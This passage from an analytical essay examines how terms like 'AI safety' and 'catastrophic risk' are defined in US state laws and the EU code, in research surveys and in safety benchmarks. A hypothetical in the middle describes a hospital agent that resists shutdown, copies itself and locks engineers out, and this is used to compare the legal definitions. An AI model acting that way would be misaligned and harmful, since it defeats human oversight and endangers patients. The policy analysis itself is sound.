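Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted a statement that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Testing for biological and chemical weapons did continue, so the statement is right about part of the work. But both reactions came within weeks of the announcement, before anyone could compare the centre's output with the institute's.

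The old name lost its usefulness in both countries because the word "safety" had become politically awkward, much as the person at the 2024 meeting had feared, and not because companies had diluted it. British ministers no longer wanted their institute to deal with bias and free speech, and Lutnick associated the American institute's past with censorship.

International summits also dropped the word "safety" from their titles. Britain held the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The AI Seoul Summit followed in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. Each host picked its own title, so the sequence is weak evidence about what happened to any one word. Still, "action" and "impact" would do badly on Sartori's test, since it is hard to think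 of an AI topic that a summit with either name would have to exclude.

### More than 50 people

California left "AI safety" alone and defined a narrower term. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute to" either of two results. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property, not counting a fall in share prices. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

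1. It provides "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The three exceptions are information already available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group Brookings estimated at about five to eight companies.

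New York first used a different term, "critical harm", which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined as death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a weapon of the four kinds, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The governor signed this version in December 2025, having already negotiated changes to it, and signed the changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops "critical harm" and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. An Illinois law takes effect on the same day, and Davis Wright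 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

The threshold of 50 is close to the dozens of deaths that Krueger feared "catastrophic risk" might come to mean, and an incident could pass it without killing anyone if enough people were badly hurt. The threshold fell while California's legislators were working on the bill, from more than 100 people in an early analysis for the State Assembly to more than 50 in a later one.

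Legislators had a sensible reason to set a low threshold, even though it looks like Haslam's vertical creep. A law that applied only to risks of a million deaths would let a company ignore many smaller disasters. The definition is also much stricter about the cause of harm than about its scale. A model that gives thousands of patients bad advice has not created a catastrophic risk under California law unless it also does one of the three things the law lists.

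### Europe's two lists

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition does not set a minimum number of deaths.

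That could cover nearly anything, so the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which guides companies that sign it, names four risks in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

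CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess these four and also look for others. The code's examples of others include discrimination, privacy, the environment, hateful content and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The code therefore has a short list that would satisfy most catastrophic-risk researchers and a long one that might satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini. The short list changed during drafting. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, says that the drafters "seesawed" and that early versions also listed infringement of fundamental rights.

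The code is unusually precise about "alignment". It lists "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" as separate tendencies of a model, alongside invented facts, bias and unreliability. It treats all of these as possible sources of systemic risk, not as risks in themselves. Jha and colleagues later asked researchers for similar precision.

### One incident, four versions

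Suppose a hospital group uses an agent built on a frontier model to run its computer network. When engineers try to shut the agent down for an update, it copies itself to another machine and locks them out for two days. Doctors can't reach medical records, 60 patients die or suffer serious injury, and the damage comes to $200 million.

Under the three states' shared wording, the incident is a catastrophic risk that has come true, provided the risk was foreseeable, because the agent evaded its user's control and harmed more than 50 people. The developer would have 15 days to report it to officials in California, and 72 hours in New York or Illinois once those laws apply. Under New York's first version, it would not have been a critical harm, because 60 victims and $200 million in damage fall below the thresholds of 100 victims and $1 billion. In Europe, the number of victims would not matter,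 because the engineers could not shut the model down.

Small changes to the story give different results.

| What happens | California, and New York and Illinois from 2027 | New York's first version | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent evades control and 60 people die or are badly hurt | Catastrophic risk; developer must report | No critical harm, but probably a reportable "safety incident" | Loss of control |
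| The agent evades control and 40 people die or are badly hurt | Below the threshold, but developer must still report | Probably a safety incident | Loss of control |
| The agent evades control and nobody is hurt | Probably nothing to report | Probably a safety incident | Loss of control |
| A chatbot invents drug doses and 60 patients die over a year | Not covered | Not covered | None of the four named risks, but possibly a risk to public health |

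The state laws cover the case with 40 victims because they also define a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so one injured patient would be enough. If nobody is hurt, the developer has to report the incident only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, and did so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agent in the example defied a hospital, so that rule probably would not apply.

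New York's first version would probably have covered that near miss, because it counted a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request as a safety incident if this gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. The amendment lowered the number of victims required and added evasion of control to the main definition, but it also removed some of the warning signs that a researcher who fears takeover would most want to hear about.

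The word "alignment" did not distinguish cases like the one in the last row from the others. All three state laws exclude this case from catastrophic risk, for reasons that are clear without knowing the developer's motives. The laws also use "safety" more narrowly than most official documents do, since the invented doses would not count as a critical safety incident even though they killed 60 people.

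### What falls outside

A threshold also excludes some dangers that worry catastrophic-risk researchers. The requirement of a single incident leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which no single event does the damage. The threshold would also exclude a group's use of a perfectly obedient AI to help plan a coup, if people directed the AI throughout and it gave no help with the listed weapons. It would exclude a cyberattack that criminals supervised closely, although the EU code expressly includes models that make such attacks easier for malicious people.

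The definition of catastrophic risk does not distinguish between 51 serious injuries and human extinction, so a company that reports a lower risk may have reduced the chance of either. Readers interested in existential safety in particular would need the company's full assessment, but the law requires the company to publish only a summary.

### Does enforcement hold the meaning still?

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation. In New York the limit will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the first version of the law. False claims about "alignment" never carried such fines, but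 the fines are small. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Companies also keep much control over what the term means in practice. Each large developer must publish a framework describing its thresholds for deciding whether a model *could* pose a catastrophic risk. The law sets the harm at more than 50 people, but the company chooses the tests. One developer might investigate as soon as a model helps a biology student with a difficult step, while another might wait until it can guide a novice through the whole process. Both could be using the legal definition correctly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than the others by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the act, which may not be the same as checking whether its thresholds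 are any good.

Outsiders might not notice if officials began to interpret the terms more loosely, because incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. The public will see only anonymous totals, the first of them from California in 2027. Even within SB 53, "critical safety incident" has two meanings. In the section that protects whistleblowers, an incident can involve any foundation model, including those below the frontier threshold, and the theft of model weights counts even if it leads only to property damage.

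Legislators can change a definition faster than a research community changes its habits. New York changed one before its law took effect. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the state's law covers. That review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the law may come to apply to different companies and models while its definition of the harm stays the same.

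Congress could replace these state definitions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June to override state AI laws, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would also do so. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress pre-empted the state laws and set its own threshold for "catastrophic risk" at 1,000 deaths, or at ten, the term would have a new legal meaning in California, New York and Illinois, even if companies and researchers still used it as before.

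## What studies of papers and company documents show

Legislators can settle what a term means in court, but the treadmill view is mainly about how researchers and companies use terms elsewhere. Several groups have studied that use by classifying published papers and reading what companies write about themselves. None set out to test the treadmill view, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

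### "Safety" before AI

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts its account of safety with the engineers who try to keep aircraft, cars and power stations from hurting people. These engineers call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards for electronic systems and for cars rely on this idea. People who complain that product teams took over "AI safety" usually assume that the term began much later, with researchers worried about extinction.

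Compared with that definition, "safety" in AI has crept in both of Haslam's directions. It has spread horizontally to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and to existential risk, and vertically to milder psychological harm. Engineers already counted severe injuries such as trauma as safety problems, but people who study AI now also count the anxiety or loneliness that a chatbot causes its users.

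On Fearnley and Habli's account, people who make products reliable used the word "safety" first, and people who worry about superintelligence then applied it to a new subject. This makes existential risk a later addition to its meaning, which reverses the usual story about capture. Fearnley and Habli name major AI companies among those who tie "AI safety" to existential threats, and give governments, academics and research institutes as examples of those who extended it to injustice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, asked the British government in 2023 for an "expansive" definition.

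Whether "safety" broadened, and who broadened it, depends on where one starts.

| Starting point | What "safety" meant there | What looks like a change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | No unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment | The addition of existential risk, injustice and milder distress |
| The circle that Krueger and Critch describe, before about 2015 | Preventing extinction, though people seldom said so | The addition of self-driving cars, biased models and rude chatbots |
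| Company "trust and safety" teams, as Nelson describes them | Preventing many kinds of harm | An attempt to narrow the term to catastrophe |

All three rows could be accurate, because they describe different people. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. Comparing "mouse" in zoology with "mouse" in computing would similarly reveal a new meaning without showing that zoologists had changed theirs.

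One of the additions, existential risk, is also open to dispute. An engineer who counts one death as a safety failure would presumably count eight billion deaths as one too, so extinction looks like an extreme case of an old harm. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes people losing the power to run their own affairs, and that it concerns speculative future systems. The second point seems stronger to me than the first, but only as a remark about causes, because a machine that pursues its own aims is a new cause of harm.

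The paper attributes the creep mainly to the technology, since AI systems are more complex, adaptable and widespread than the machines that safety engineers used to assess. This helps explain the new attention to lonely chatbot users. It explains the addition of existential risk less well, because people were writing about "Friendly AI" in the early 2000s, long before anyone had built a system that could plausibly threaten humanity. The paper's evidence is a set of quotations, mostly from 2020 onwards, rather than a count of how often people used each meaning.

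Khlaaf (2023), another safety engineer, goes further and argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that alignment is not a part of safety at all. To an engineer, "the system should do what people want" is a requirement, and safety concerns the harm a system may do even while it meets its requirements. For example, a self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn, while a separate safety rule would forbid it to cross the lane boundary if that forced other drivers to brake or swerve sharply. Khlaaf thinks that AI developers who treat requirements as safety rules have excused themselves from safety work. By this standard, "alignment" was a poor name for safety research even before any company diluted its meaning.

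Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether the creep is good or bad overall. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 summit that its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". But they also think the creep could improve clarity. In industries such as nuclear power, a company writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safety" may refer to a dozen harms, the writer has to specify which ones the case covers. A broad word may therefore lead people to make the precise statements that Jha and colleagues want.

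### Eight kinds of risk in 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also start from safety engineering but make nearly the opposite complaint, that recent discussion has narrowed "AI safety" to existential risk. They reviewed the academic literature to show how much else it contains.

They searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This gave them 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383, about one in seven, and sorted them by the risk each paper addressed.

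The largest of the eight groups deals with noise and outliers, such as blurred photographs or wrongly labelled data that make an image classifier fail. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contains the papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with work on whether an AI would let people correct it. Other groups also contain research that matters to people who fear an AI takeover. The group on "lack of control enforcement" includes both work on AI systems that develop goals of their own and a well-known paper on training language models to follow instructions, the kind of training that made chatbots usable.

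The review shows that much peer-reviewed research fits a broad definition of AI safety. It is much weaker evidence about what researchers *call* AI safety. A search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness whose authors may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh partly guarded against this by excluding papers that did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, but they still had to judge what counted.

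The choice of sources skews the result in the same direction. The review leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many catastrophic-risk researchers publish, and includes few preprints. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this and call for a wider study. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, so it covers almost nothing from the period when governments founded AI safety institutes and then renamed them.

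### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested whether people who study the harms of AI work together, as one might expect if "safety" now covers nearly all of those harms. They looked at who had written papers together rather than at citations, which they consider a noisier sign of real engagement.

The researchers started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, kept the papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to remove those that were not really about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

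They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking those who had written together. Their main result is that 83.1% of links joined people in the same category. That number is hard to interpret because 51% of the people in the network had used vocabulary from both fields and so belonged to a third, mixed category.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps, where each step goes from a person to one of their co-authors. They found that 16.9% of pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same people. The actual share is about a fifth lower, so on this measure the two communities are further apart than chance would make them, but not cut off from each other.

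Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors, and it would exist whatever the fields were called.

The study gives the clarity view some support. Over 90% of the papers used specialist terms from only one of the two lists, so readers may still be able to identify a paper's field from words such as "corrigibility" and "reward hacking", even if they can't from "safety". But Roytburg and Miller chose the lists to separate the fields. The division was also between safety and ethics, rather than between catastrophic-risk work and product safety. Their description of safety runs from robustness to existential risk, so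 a paper on making a product reliable could be grouped with a paper on takeover.

### What companies research, and what they say about it

Accusations of capture are mostly about companies, and two studies examine what companies publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. The researchers found 80 such papers and put each in the category that fit it best.

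| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking, honesty, safety by design and unlearning | 10 | 13% |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 | 1% |
| Safety among many AI systems, and control of untrusted ones | 0 | 0% |

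The largest category also has obvious commercial value. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult its users, which protects the company's reputation. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to work on some of the neglected subjects, including deliberately misaligned models and safety when many AI systems interact, and suggested that governments or charities might have to fund that work.

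Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and it proved useful for products later. This is almost the reverse of capture, in which companies call product work "safety", though a critic could take the table as evidence of that. The category also includes methods for supervising AI systems that are better than people at a task, and some of these methods were of little use to any product at the time. Delaney and colleagues decided which papers counted as safety research, so the table describes what companies studied, not how they used the word.

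Companies may also keep some safety research to themselves, for commercial or security reasons, and the count would miss it. Delaney and colleagues corrected an earlier version that wrongly left out some papers. Their figures cover 2022 to mid-2024, and company research may be quite different now.

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 safety-related documents from three companies that make general-purpose chatbots. It uses critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading for studying how a text gives some people authority and takes responsibility away from others.

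In these documents, companies divide responsibility for safety among themselves, their users and governments, but leave it unclear who is accountable for failures. They present risk as wide-ranging and urgent, and safety as a continuous process of monitoring, testing and gradual release. De and colleagues think this makes companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

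The idea of safety as a process may matter most for the question of names. A company that says it is always working on safety has not said what result would show that it had failed or, in Sartori's terms, what safety excludes. This would be a problem whether the company used "safety" to mean preventing extinction or preventing offensive jokes.

De and colleagues understand safety to involve inclusion, equal access and accountability, and unlike catastrophic-risk researchers, they worry that companies and researchers treat it too narrowly, as a technical matter. A researcher who fears AI takeover could read the same 75 documents and conclude that they treat safety too broadly. The method relies on interpretation, so other readers might reach other conclusions. The study also doesn't compare older documents with newer ones, so it can't show whether companies changed what they meant by "safety".

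### Do safety tests measure safety?

A company can also broaden a term through the numbers it reports. If a "safety score" rises whenever a model becomes more capable, the company can announce progress on safety each time it trains a bigger model. *Safetywashing*, a paper by Ren and colleagues based on an idea from Dan Hendrycks, measured how often this could happen.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They combined each model's 12 results into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results on which the models differ most. That single combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

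Next they ranked the models by capability and again by their results on a safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. This measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose there are only five models. The two most capable swap places on the safety test, so do the two least capable, and the middle one stays where it was. Four models have moved by one place. Squaring each model's change of place and adding the squares gives 4, and the correlation is:

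1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

Ren and colleagues, who report correlations as percentages, found in 2024 that MT-Bench scores had a 78.7% correlation with general ability. MT-Bench rates how good a chatbot's answers are in conversation, and people used it as a test of alignment. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two "safety" tests followed general ability at least as closely as ordinary ability tests did.

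More capable models did worse, however, on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with a correlation of −66.8%. Scores on about half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to guess in advance which ones would be, and even two measures of the same property could differ in this respect. A common measure of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, mostly tracked accuracy, while another hardly did.

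These correlations show that safetywashing would be easy, but not that anyone has done it. The paper gives one example of a company misusing a test. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to reveal bias and includes some questions with clear answers only for comparison. Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models, although these results mostly reflect general ability. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and do not claim that it was deliberate.

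They also list three sources of safetywashing: people assume that anything by a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. All three are plausible, but the correlations are not evidence for any of them.

A safety improvement can be real even if it correlates highly with general capability. A medical chatbot that recommends fewer wrong doses because it knows more medicine will harm fewer patients. *Safetywashing* proposes to define AI safety research as work on goals that are measurably separable from general capability gains. That definition would exclude much of the chatbot's improvement, which a safety engineer would probably consider a central example of safety. The definition is useful to a funder who wants to pay for work that companies would not do anyway, but it also gives a respected word a new meaning, much like the definitions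 Stevenson described.

### Later tests of the same question

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 analysis exactly, but three later studies asked similar questions about newer models.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four tests of AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The usual R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The correlation falls to 0.16 when the score counts only how often a model recognises harmless records as harmless, so the test can look like a measure of capability or not, depending on the scoring. The usual score is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

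The models' safety ranking also depended on the test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm and last at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can do well partly because it lacks the skill to finish. A buyer who saw only the words "best safety score" would not know which test the seller meant.

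Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can easily mislead. Across seven models, two of the tests had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. This is a reason for some caution about the 2024 figures, which are based on 26 models, several from the same families.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to take dangerous actions, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It took its capability scores from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. About 16 months earlier, Ren and colleagues had used the same site, under its earlier name, as a test of *alignment*. Researchers had therefore used one leaderboard to measure both capability and alignment, the two things they were trying to tell apart.

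*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages. Attacks succeeded less often against models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.47, but this shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages. That does not contradict the 2024 result, because Ren and colleagues were studying the differences between models, which this adjustment removes.

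The later results suggest that the link between safety scores and capability still varies a good deal from test to test, as it did in 2024. They do not support the claim that "safety" benchmarks just measure capability.

### What this means for the treadmill view

The treadmill view holds only if a term was once precise. Fearnley and Habli identify one such term, "safety" as engineers used it, but it did not single out extinction. Their paper does not show that "AI safety" had a precise meaning among catastrophic-risk researchers.

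The claim that prestige attracts newcomers has some indirect support. Delaney and colleagues explain why companies would gain from a reputation for safety, and Ren and colleagues explain why grant applicants would. But neither group checked whether these incentives led anyone to adopt the word. The history of "mechanistic interpretability" remains better evidence on this point.

None of the studies shows that newcomers' use broadened the term. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the field is broad, and De and colleagues found that companies use "safety" in a way that is hard to define. But a term can be broad because companies extended its meaning, because its first users chose a vague word, or because the technology began to cause new kinds of harm, and the resulting papers and documents usually look the same in all three cases.

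A little new evidence suggests that replacement terms drift too. "Scalable oversight" began as a name for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. *Safetywashing* reports that researchers increasingly use it for feedback on a model's reasoning steps and for making models better at mathematics. The paper cites only two examples, both from 2023 or 2024, so this is a reason to look for drift rather than proof of it. The paper also describes a similar change in measurement, in which early image recognition researchers proposed robustness scores that adjusted for a model's general ability and later researchers dropped the adjustment. This suggests that a careful qualifier may not survive everyday use.

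### A study that could date the change

A better study would track the terms over time and record who used them. Researchers would collect conference papers, forum posts and archived company pages from about 2012 onwards, then select every passage containing an exact phrase such as "AI safety" or "AI alignment", whatever its subject. This would avoid the problem in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, where the reviewers' search terms affected how broad the field looked.

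Readers who did not know a passage's date or author would then classify it by subject, such as extinction, bias or a product's reliability. The researchers could calculate the share of passages on each subject for each year, separately for long-standing catastrophic-risk researchers, company staff and everyone else.

The separate figures matter because the total can mislead. Suppose that in the first year, long-standing researchers write 90 passages, 10% of them about product safety, and companies write 10, 80% of them about product safety. Product safety is then the subject of 17 of the 100 passages. Five years later, its share has risen to more than 60%. That could have happened in at least two ways.

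| | Long-standing researchers | Companies | Product safety overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90 passages, 10% on product safety | 10 passages, 80% | 17% |
| Later, if companies flood in | 90 passages, 10% | 300 passages, 80% | 64% |
| Later, if the first users change | 90 passages, 60% | 10 passages, 80% | 62% |

A newcomer to the field would notice much the same change in either case. But only the middle row fits the story of capture, and the last row fits Krueger's account of "AI safety". If long-standing researchers changed how they used a term only after many companies had entered the field, that would suggest the companies' use had spread to them.

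Some people would be hard to classify, such as the alignment researchers who moved from the forums to companies, so the study should record when each person first used the term and where they worked at the time.

Timing alone would not establish the cause either, because GPT-3 gave companies a reason to talk about alignment and everyone else a new kind of system to study. Both groups might have changed how they used the term at about the same time without influencing each other. The researchers could partly address this by comparing terms. If language models caused the change, related terms that companies never adopted, such as "existential safety", should have broadened too. If only the terms that companies adopted broadened, soon after each adoption, the case for capture would be much stronger than it is now.

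## Experiments and before-and-after studies of changed names

Researchers can't easily use published texts to separate the effect of a new name from everything else that changed in the same years. In an experiment, they can describe the same thing to randomly chosen groups under different names, so that any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the name. Researchers have done this with the word "AI". Doctors have also renamed whole diseases, and others have studied what happened next.

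### One system under many names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested names for software that makes decisions about people. In their first study, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten terms with no explanation of the system behind it. They rated the system's competence at an average of 4.01 out of 5 when it was called "artificial intelligence" and 3.44 when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model". The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, but only 11% in how complex it seemed.

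The same people also judged whether the system would be better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans led people to treat every term as "not a human".

In the second study, 622 people read about a worker named Chris. In one version, a system listens to his calls with customers and evaluates his performance. In the other, it assigns him to check a part of a factory machine. The wording was otherwise the same whether the story called the decision-maker a manager or used one of six technical names. These were the average ratings for trust, from 1 to 7:

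| Who or what decides | Evaluating Chris's work | Assigning Chris's work |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

For evaluating work, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence", a difference of nearly one standard deviation, which psychologists would call large. For assigning work, however, people trusted the statistical model least. Fairness ratings followed a similar pattern, but the name had no significant effect on a seven-question measure of procedural justice. Each average comes from only 40 to 48 people, so a repeat of the study might well rank names with similar scores differently.

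The task affected trust more than the name did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher when it assigned work than when it evaluated work, about twice the largest gap between any two technical names.

Langer and colleagues partly repeated an older study, which had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager who assigned work. They got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but under the other four names, participants trusted it significantly less than the manager. They conclude that the choice of word can determine whether a study seems to replicate. This is probably true, but one of those four names was "algorithm", the word in the original study, so something besides the name must also have differed between the studies.

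A larger experiment found less of an effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of fictional products, one described as if it were a person and the other in plain technical language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the humanlike description. Exceptions included a recommender system called IntelliTrade. In one study, 64% of the people who chose it had seen the humanlike description, compared with about half expected by chance.

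### Names for the field

These experiments changed the name of a machine, not of a research field. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and funders, came closer to testing field names in a set of pilot studies. It split about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One saw only names, such as "existential risk reduction", another saw only descriptions of what the names stand for, and the third saw both. Everyone rated how much they liked each item.

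Most names were less popular without a description, mainly because more people gave neutral answers. Rethink Priorities suspects that these people didn't know what the names meant. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well even on its own, but "existential security" did not.

Another pilot asked about 1,200 British adults to rate names and descriptions together. In the discussion under *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, the researchers reported average ratings of 6.00 out of 7 for "AI safety", 5.95 for "global catastrophic risk reduction" and 4.75 for "longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They cautioned that the ratings were partly comparisons because each person had rated several items.

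The rating shows that the phrase "AI safety" is popular, but not which kind of work people thought they were approving. The study described AI safety as "ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation", according to *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?*, a page on a prediction market. Someone who wanted chatbots to stop giving bad medical advice could like that as much as someone who feared extinction.

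Outsiders' reactions to a name are also hard to predict. The researchers had people bet on the results in six prediction markets, and four of the markets were wrong. One wrong prediction was that "effective giving" would be more popular than "AI safety". A researcher who feels sure that a new name will appeal to ministers should probably test it first.

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 have mostly varied the policy or the message, not the name. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people in seven countries generally preferred safety to innovation, but those are two different goals. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 59% supported federal national-security testing. The two questions described different proposals, so the 12-point gap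 may reflect voters' views of those proposals rather than a preference for the word "safety" over "security".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that attention to extinction leads people to neglect other harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. The review adds that this does not show what happens to funding and regulation, where Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the neglect to occur.

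### Schizophrenia in Japan

From 1937, the official Japanese name for schizophrenia was *Seishin-Bunretsu-Byo*, or "mind-splitting disease". Critics who found the name humiliating proposed a change in 1993. In 2002, the Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology replaced it with *Togo-Shitcho-Sho*, or "integration disorder", to reduce the stigma and social disadvantages that came with the diagnosis.

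*Overview of Stigma against Psychiatric Illnesses and Advancements of Anti-Stigma Activities* reports that doctors told 37% of patients their diagnosis in 2002 and 70% by 2004. This is the best evidence in either field that a new name can change what people do. Doctors probably told more patients because it is easier to tell someone about a disorder of integration than to say that their mind has split.

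The figures have no comparison group, because the name changed for the whole country at once. Openness may also have been growing before the renaming, since the share of inpatients who could report their own diagnosis rose from 16% in 1977 to 55% in 2014. But a slow trend is unlikely to explain a rise of 33 percentage points in two years.

The effect on attitudes is less certain. Young Japanese people had strongly associated the old name with "criminal", and *Is schizophrenia disappearing?* says the association weakened under the new one. *Schizophrenia*, a review of research on the illness, cites a systematic review that linked renaming to better attitudes. South Korea changed its term in 2011. However, *Data-mining analysis of media frame effects on social perception of schizophrenia renaming* says studies of renaming have given inconsistent results across countries. It also notes that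 the news often connects patients with violent crime, which a new name does not prevent. A Japanese study of newly trained doctors, *Influence of contact with schizophrenia on implicit attitudes towards schizophrenia patients*, still described prejudice as prevalent even among medical professionals.

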